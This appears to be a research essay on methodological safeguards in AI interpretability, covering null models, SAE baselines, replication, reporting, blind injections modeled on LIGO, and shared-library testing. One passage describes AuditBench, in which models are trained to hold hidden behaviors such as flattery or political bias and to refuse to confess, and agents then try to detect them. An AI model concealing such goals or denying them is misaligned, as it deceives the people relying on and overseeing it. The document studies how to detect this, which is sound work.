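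The pragmatic approach partly addresses this concern, because a proxy task can test understanding. For example, researchers have trained a model to have a hidden goal and then asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Correctly predicting the effect of an intervention is also evidence of understanding. But any fixed task can mislead. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". Such a detector would do very well on a careless benchmark. Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, uses proxy tasks to check a finding at the end but is wary of letting them guide the search. His team has done well using tasks this way.

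### Newer methods

If tools had fixed the field's questions for good, researchers wouldn't keep producing methods that ask different ones. At least four kinds of work count against that:

- Weight decomposition, such as the VPD method that Linsefors cites, starts from what the model can compute, whereas an SAE starts from the activations on some set of texts.
- Attribution graphs trace how features influence each other on the way from a prompt to an answer. Anthropic pioneered them, and Neuronpedia lets visitors draw one for their own prompt.
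- Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in plain English, without a dictionary of latents.
- Studies of long reasoning look at text that a model writes over many steps, as DeepMind did with Gemini.

These methods differ in how far they depart from the older approach. Attribution graphs usually run on transcoders, which share the SAE's assumption that a few features from a learned dictionary explain each activation, so they widen the range of questions without changing the theory much. Descriptions in plain English depart further, but *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to the description, and that the describing model may make things up. Reading a model's reasoning takes very little effort, so it may be the next tool that researchers overuse. The return to neurons is also a change of direction, whichever side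 is right about how readable neurons are.

### Tools, beliefs and money

The field does seem to have narrowed, in three ways that have lasted for different lengths of time. The leading laboratories concentrated on SAEs for about a year and a half, from late 2023 until DeepMind's negative results in March 2025. Researchers focused on a few small models for longer, at least from 2019 until 2024, and may only now be studying a wider range. The reliance on short prompts with one-token answers is the oldest of the three and has changed the least.

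For SAEs, shared beliefs look like the main cause. Researchers already suspected that superposition hid a model's features, and Anthropic's results persuaded many of them that SAEs could recover those features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey, still lists superposition and linear representations among the hypotheses that "motivate and constrain" later methods. Status may have helped too. In a comment on DeepMind's post, a critic who had argued against mechanistic interpretability for years, and so had a stake in the verdict, blamed a "genius worship culture" for the approach's dominance. Still, a few people could plausibly have that kind of influence in a field with 50 jobs.

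The history of probing shows that opinion can change how much researchers use a method, even when the tools stay the same. Graichen and colleagues count 27 probing studies of BERT-style models in 2022 and only 11 in 2023, after Yonatan Belinkov published an influential critique of probing. Probes were as easy to run as before. Some of the drop must have another cause, since researchers were also moving from BERT-style to GPT-style models.

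The evidence on funding and careers is thinner. Sharkey and colleagues say that company research teams strongly influence the field, and that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* adds that a paper can get published for a new method without showing that the method is useful. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called them insufficiently actionable. These incentives would favor a new SAE design over a test of whether SAEs help, even if there were no convenient library.

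Tools probably mattered most for people outside the big laboratories, who depended on free dictionaries, small models and tutorials. The measures that came with the tools also had an effect, as DeepMind's experience with reconstruction error suggests. But the narrowing around SAEs was mostly recoverable, since researchers eventually tested the method on problems they could state without it, and several changed direction when it did worse than other methods. The preference for short prompts is more worrying, because a patching experiment on a one-token answer can succeed every time without showing how a model reasons over a thousand tokens.

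## Safeguards for findings, tools and research agendas

Artifacts and the narrowing of research questions call for different safeguards. Researchers can check their own findings, but maintainers also need ways to test the shared tools, and funders need ways to see which questions those tools leave out. Some of these safeguards are already in use, while others are suggestions that nobody in interpretability seems to have tried.

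### Choosing a null model

The most useful check on a single finding is to run the whole analysis on a null model, as Eklund and colleagues did with scans of resting people. The right null depends on the claim:

| Claim | Null model | Result that would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training produced this structure | The same network with random weights | The random network has it too |
| These layers compute the answer | Random weights in those layers only | A probe reads the answer equally well |
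| The ability appeared late in training | Copies saved early in training | The early copies have it too |
| An SAE learned the model's directions | An SAE whose directions stay random | It scores as well |
| Neurons are special units | Random mixtures of neurons | They look equally simple |
| A probe found a concept | The same probe trained on shuffled labels | It does as well |
| These heads carry out the task | Random sets of equally many heads | Removing them does as much damage |

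Few of these comparisons are routine, though most are already in use somewhere. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), for example, calls comparison with random sets of equal size a common practice and averages over ten such sets.

Researchers who compare a trained model with a randomly weighted one also have to choose which random weights to use. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, random weights on the same scale as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's weights from before training did, perhaps because training changes how large the weights are. Someone who had used only the initial weights would have seen a wider gap and given training too much credit.

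A badly matched null can even reverse a result. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran automatic circuit finders on GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of settings and summarized each circuit in a short statement about its size and where in the model it lies. Two combinations gave different statements 73% of the time, compared with 68% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the circuit finders looked less consistent than chance. But the largest random circuits always gave the same statement, because a random draw of 1,000 of GPT-2's 32,491 connections touches every attention head and MLP. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed 27% of the time and the random ones 42%.

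Null tests can also be too easy to pass. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares a direction fitted to labeled examples with two alternatives. A random direction that resembles the model's usual activations shows whether any ordinary direction would have the same effect. Shuffling the labels and refitting shows whether the fitting procedure would produce the effect from meaningless labels, and this turned out to be the stricter and more informative test. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude was asked to name a small network's task from its weights. One control reordered the hidden units, which doesn't change what the network does, but this test was nearly trivial. A more demanding control included untrained networks and always gave Claude the option to answer "untrained".

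Researchers should pick the null model that most resembles the real system but lacks the structure they claim to have found. Beating it rules out only one alternative explanation.

### What a score of 0.90 is worth

The frozen baselines for SAEs show how much a null can change the meaning of a score. Suppose a trained SAE gets an automated interpretability score of 0.90 and its soft-frozen baseline gets 0.87. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, half of the texts activate the latent, so guessing scores 0.50. The share of the score above chance that the baseline can't match is

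$$\frac{0.90-0.87}{0.90-0.50}=\frac{0.03}{0.40}=7.5\%$$

Of the 0.40, 0.03 is what the SAE gains from moving its directions freely. This doesn't include everything the SAE learned, because the baseline also trains its encoder and can turn each direction a little. To measure everything that training the SAE contributed, a researcher would have to leave both the encoder and the decoder random. To measure what the language model learned, the researcher would train an ordinary SAE on a random model.

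The trained SAE scores 0.90 against a baseline of 0.87, so it closes 23% of the 0.13 gap between the baseline and a perfect score. When both scores are this close to the maximum, a harder test would be more informative than a debate about how to express the gain as a percentage.

There is also some uncertainty in the scores. The paper's abstract gives the baseline as 0.87 and its results section gives 0.88, which would reduce the share from 7.5% to 5%. Each score is an average over 200 latents from a single training run. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of

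$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2}{200}+\frac{0.1^2}{200}}=0.01$$

A gap of 0.03 would then be too large to attribute to the choice of latents, but it might still change from one training run to the next.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the SAE, and reading the gap on each measure separately instead of giving one verdict. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one A100, a graphics processor common in research, so adding all three baselines quadruples the training time, and running everything with three seeds takes about 144 hours. That is manageable for a laboratory but expensive for a student. Whoever publishes a dictionary could publish its frozen baselines too, though nobody seems to have tried this. DeepMind, for example, could train them once for Gemma Scope, and everyone who uses it could make the comparison without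 training their own.

### Repeating a finding

How much a replication catches depends on what the researcher changes. Training an SAE again with a second seed is well worth the doubled compute, because so many latents don't reappear. Changing the seed revealed much less about circuits in Mahale's experiment, where the seed only decided which prompts the circuit finder saw. Fixing the seed lowered the rate of disagreement by about 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the metric lowered it by 14. A researcher who reports a small error bar over five seeds may have varied a choice that hardly matters. It is better to vary a choice that another laboratory might make differently, such as the metric or the ablation.

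A second implementation catches faults in how a library loads or reads a model. Since TransformerLens and nnsight now usually run the same HuggingFace code, the best comparison is with the developer's own release, if there is one. Checking the effect of weight preprocessing is easier. TransformerLens has a setting that keeps the old hook point names but doesn't change the weights, so old analysis code can run on the original weights after a small change. The researcher has to load a fresh copy of the model for each version, because the library overwrites the weights and can't restore them. This check usually takes an hour or two, but it can't catch an artifact of the method itself.

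Some preprocessing problems are easy to avoid. Centering can change a measured contribution to a single logit from positive to negative, but it doesn't affect the difference between two logits, so researchers can report that difference instead. When preprocessing affects the quantity being measured and there is no such alternative, as with composition scores, they can report results for both the original and the processed weights.

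### What to report

Many of these checks help readers only if the paper mentions them. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues propose steps modeled on ordinary statistical reporting:

1. Define the target: the behavior and inputs to explain, the questions an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error.
2. Report how much error remains even with the chosen explanation.
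3. Work out whether the evidence supports one explanation or several, and if several, report them all.
4. Give the uncertainty across seeds, datasets, interventions and analysis choices.
5. Compare the result with suitable null models.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, what it assumes, and which alternatives remain.

The third step is probably the least familiar. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output for both inputs, and so does a circuit with only B. A researcher reporting this honestly would say that either circuit is enough. The researcher then sets A to 1 while the input is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0, so it fails. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving the circuit that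 contains both.

Méloux and colleagues don't expect every paper to use their formal notation, and they exempt exploratory work that aims to produce hypotheses. Following all six steps makes a researcher's choice of target visible, but it doesn't prevent them from choosing one that favors their preferred explanation.

### Phantoms and blind injections

These checks help researchers judge a single result. They are less useful for showing whether a tool would find something that is there, which other sciences test by giving an instrument a known signal.

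Hospitals check scanners with phantoms, objects of known shape and composition that staff scan in place of a patient. The CT scale sets water at 0 and air at −1,000, so if a container of water reads 15, the scanner needs adjusting. A phantom is cheap and staff can reuse it for years, but it doesn't test the radiologist, who can miss a tumor even when the scanner measures water perfectly.

Physicists at LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory in the United States, also tested the people analyzing the data. For the 2009–2010 observing run, LIGO and its European partner Virgo let a few members secretly add fake signals to the data. They could add none, one or several, and the number was kept in a sealed envelope. On September 16, 2010, a strong signal arrived that looked like two dense stars spiraling into each other. The analysts knew it might be fake but treated it as real, and asked astronomers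 to point telescopes at the part of the sky it likely came from.

To build a null for how often noise could produce such a signal, the teams used their standard method of shifting one detector's record in time relative to the other's, so that any match had to be a coincidence. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that the signal was louder than all of these coincidences in its mass range. The teams estimated that noise would produce such a signal about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, a separate committee checked the work, and everyone voted to publish. On March 14, 2011, in front of about 300 people, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

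In a talk published by LIGO (2017), a participant called this a "discovery fire drill" and said it had made the collaboration agree for the first time on how much evidence a discovery needs. That agreement may have been more useful than the software test.

The physicists also made mistakes that anyone copying their method should avoid. The program that created the fake signal used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error at one detector. As a result, the analysts placed the signal in the wrong part of the sky and thought it came from two black holes, when it was meant to represent a black hole and a neutron star. In an earlier run, the organizers had added a fake signal during heavy ground vibration in Louisiana, and a filter for bad data removed it from the final list. Nobody learned whether the analysts would have recognized that signal without help, because it was revealed before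 they had gone through the events that the filter rejected, according to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010).

### Networks with known answers

Compiled transformers, which run a known program, already give interpretability researchers something like the phantoms used to test medical scanners. Miller and colleagues used one to recheck three circuit-finding methods. These networks are easy to test and ideal for catching faults in a method, but they are so small and tidy that a good result on them is only weak evidence that the method will work on a large model.

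Somani came closer to a realistic test by installing a short program in place of attention in a GPT-2-sized model. The program helps the model close a quotation with the right kind of mark. The finished circuit has three connections, and Somani used a solver to confirm that it chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in the test. In experiments with smaller models, Somani installed a program and then trained the rest of the model to work with it. The model performed well but had learned to bypass the program. A tool that did not find the program there would have been correct, because the model was not using it. Before using a planted mechanism to judge a tool, researchers should therefore remove the mechanism and check that the behavior breaks.

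In other tests, researchers train a model to have a chosen behavior but don't specify the mechanism that produces it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests. They trained in each behavior in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI agent then questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

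With chat alone, the agent included the right answer in 35.5% of runs. A tool that made the model continue many different pieces of text raised this to 58.0%. SAEs helped little overall, though in one set of runs they raised success at finding a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. A tool that describes activations in words reached 14 in 16 on the same model. This kind of test guards against both artifacts and narrowing because it compares SAEs with other tools.

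Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviors may not resemble natural ones, since narrow training can leave traces that are unusually easy to read. In their results, success also depended heavily on the training recipe. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that examine the model's internals helped on the easiest type but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training against confessing. A benchmark with only one training recipe could have made those tools look reliable.

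I think the objection limits what a success can show more than what a failure can show.

A tool that can't find a deliberately planted behavior will probably miss subtler natural ones too, but finding the planted behavior doesn't show that the tool can find those subtler ones.

### A blind injection for interpretability

Interpretability researchers have already borrowed part of LIGO's practice of testing analysts with secretly planted signals. In one auditing game, four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model, and three found it. People can play each game only once, because they then know the answer. AuditBench uses AI agents, which can repeat the game, but all 56 of its models have a planted behavior, so it can't measure how often a tool raises a false alarm about a model without one.

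A fuller version, which nobody seems to have run, could work like this:

1. A small committee with no stake in the tools makes ten copies of an open model. For each copy, a coin toss decides whether to plant a behavior or to train it for equally long on harmless text.
2. Someone who didn't do the planting checks that each behavior occurs and that the clean copies lack it. LIGO's two bugs show why this needs a second person.
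3. The committee seals the answers and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of them, which reveals nothing but would expose any later change.
4. Each team analyzes the models with its usual tools and writes up its claims as if for publication, including how confident it is.
5. The committee opens the envelope only after the teams have finished all their follow-up work.

A team that guesses has an $11/1024$ chance, or about 1%, of sorting at least nine of the ten models correctly, and about a 5% chance of sorting at least eight correctly. Training ten copies of a medium-sized model is fairly cheap, so the test would mainly require several weeks of each team's time.

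The committee should also keep a permanent public register of the planted models. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) describe what can happen when a register is incomplete. They reanalyzed LIGO's old data with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging on June 5, 2007. They estimated that noise would produce a signal that strong less than once in a billion years. They had already removed every documented fake signal and checked LIGO's internal records, but they later found traces of an undocumented fake in a channel that moves one of the detector's mirrors. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, a public list for the 2009–2010 run, is an example of such a register. A register is even more important for model files, because people copy, rename and retrain them, and a planted behavior could easily remain after its label is lost.

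### Tests, records and notices for shared libraries

A library needs small checks every time its code changes. TransformerLens compares its outputs with HuggingFace's, and its developers test GPT-2 with the original weights, with preprocessed weights, and with the original weights and the old hook names. If only the preprocessed version fails, the fault is probably in the preprocessing. These tests take some engineering time and catch only errors that somebody thought to test for.

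Shared tools sometimes lack even simple tests. Mahale found that one of seven circuit-finding methods in a public library stops with an error on the library's own standard task. Running each documented method once before a release would have caught the error.

Library developers could also test research results, which seems to be a new idea. Before each release, they would recalculate a few well-known findings, such as GPT-2's 20 strongest connections or the faithfulness of the circuit for the names task, and would have to explain any change. This could catch a change in defaults that alters a finding but leaves every logit the same, though it wouldn't show whether the old or new number is right.

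Good records make such changes easier to trace. Medical scanners store their settings in each image file, and an interpretability library could do the same automatically whenever it saves activations or a result, with almost no extra work for researchers. The record would include the library's version, the preprocessing, the number format, the start-of-sequence setting, and the name and seed of any SAE. Some researchers already keep similar records. Mahale, for example, linked every reported number to its settings, seed and software environment.

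Notices to past users are rarer. A migration guide reaches people who upgrade, but not someone who published with the old version and never upgraded. When car makers issue a recall, they identify the affected models and tell owners what to do. A library's developers could similarly keep a public list of every release that changed a numerical result, with the affected versions and the kinds of analysis to rerun. They could also post a notice in the public code repositories that depend on the library. Each notice might take a few hours. Readers could use the list only for papers that state which version they used.

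### Many analysts, one question

Even with checks on findings and tools, researchers can all end up asking the same questions in the same way. Giving many teams the same data shows how much the analysis shapes the answer. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) had 70 teams test the same nine hypotheses on one fMRI dataset. No two teams analyzed the data in the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) describes a similar study from another field, in which 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect, and nine didn't.

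A simple number summarizes the disagreement. If $n_c$ of $N$ analyses reach conclusion $c$, the chance that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For the soccer study, this is $1-(20\times19+9\times8)/(29\times28)$, or about 44%.

Mahale used the same formula to imitate many analysts with one program. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, 7,561 produced a circuit. The most common conclusion was that the behavior is in GPT-2's early layers, and the second most common was that it is in the late layers. Two people could therefore use the same library on the same task, make reasonable choices and contradict each other. Much of the 73% disagreement came from differences in circuit size, and the experiment covered one model and one task, so the figure may be quite different for others.

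Studies with human teams take months or years to organize, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), which replaces the teams with AI agents that vary in their underlying model and instructions. This makes the studies much easier to run. But agents that learned from the same papers may share the field's habits, and a program can only try the settings built into the software. Neither is likely to lead to a question that the popular tools can't handle.

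Interpretability would benefit from at least one study in which human teams choose their own tools. Ten teams could receive the same open model and a question such as "How does this model decide that it has reasoned long enough?" No single next token answers this, so the usual patching experiment wouldn't directly apply. If every team still reduced the question to a patching experiment, that would be fairly direct evidence that shared tools narrow the questions researchers ask.

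### The question before the tool

A safeguard that takes much less work is to write down the question before choosing the tool. This adapts preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results. The plan should state the question without naming an interpretability method, name the simplest method that might answer it, and specify what result would count as failure. For example, researchers could ask "Which prompts make this model give dangerous advice?" instead of "Which SAE latents represent danger?", because the second question names a method. An SAE might still help to answer the first.

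A few interpretability researchers already set their standards in advance. Mahale preregistered an analysis and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) set numerical pass marks before studying small transformers, and credits them with three of its most useful results. One was that attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, ranked effects in roughly reverse order near the end of training. Without a pass mark, it would have been easy to describe the method as partly successful.

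Such a plan takes about an hour to write. It doesn't suit free exploration, and a researcher can still choose a favorite tool first and then write a question to match. Funders could make that harder by asking every applicant for the question and the simplest rival method. They could also use the applications to see which questions nobody proposes.

### Paying for a second toolchain

The most expensive safeguard is to build a second set of tools that shares as little as possible with the first. Particle physicists did this at the Large Hadron Collider, where separate teams built two large detectors, ATLAS and CMS, with different designs. Both teams found the Higgs boson in 2012, which made the discovery much more convincing than two analyses of one detector's data would have been.

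A different tool can also find what the first one misses. Fong and colleagues discovered the forgotten signal from 2007 because their software can search data from a single detector. The earlier software searched only for signals that appeared in two detectors at once, and only one detector was running that day.

A second interpretability toolchain would run models from the developers' original code, train its dictionaries with separate software, and have its own maintainers. Neuronpedia's new engine covers part of this and has already exposed wrong outputs in rival engines. Building the rest would probably take a few engineers several years. Funders might reasonably ask whether the money would do more good if spent on maintaining TransformerLens.

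Using two toolchains also makes results harder to compare. Libraries with different defaults can give different composition scores for the same model, and students would have to learn both. The best compromise is probably to have both toolchains reproduce a small set of reference results before each release. Researchers could then do everyday work in whichever they prefer and check important claims in the other. If money is short, a second program for training SAEs should be funded first, since faults in SAE training are harder to notice than wrong logits.

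### A checklist

The order below is a rough judgment of value for cost. A group that publishes many dictionaries should move seeds and frozen baselines higher.

| Safeguard | Main problem it catches | Rough cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question, a simple rival method and what would count as failure | Narrowing, stories fitted afterwards | An hour | In use in a few papers |
| 2. Save versions, settings and seeds with every result | Differences nobody can trace | Minutes, if automatic | Partly in use; automatic records are a new proposal |
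| 3. Report quantities that survive preprocessing | Effects of loading defaults | Almost nothing | Partly in use |
| 4. Run the analysis on a null that fits the claim | Structure the method creates | From one extra run to several days | In use, but not routine |
| 5. Repeat with another metric and the original weights | Conclusions that depend on one setting | Hours | Partly in use |
| 6. Train a second seed, and publish frozen baselines with dictionaries | Latents that depend on chance | At least double the training | Seeds in use; publishing baselines is a new proposal |
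| 7. Retest known results before each release and notify past users of changes | Silent changes in a library | Days per release | Output tests in use; the rest is a new proposal |
| 8. Test tools blind on planted and clean models | Missed behaviors and false alarms | Weeks per team | Planted models in use; the sealed test with clean models is a new proposal |
| 9. Give many teams one question and a free choice of tools | Shared habits of analysis | Months | In use in other fields; new for interpretability |
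| 10. Fund a second toolchain | Faults that all current tools share | Years of engineering | New proposal |
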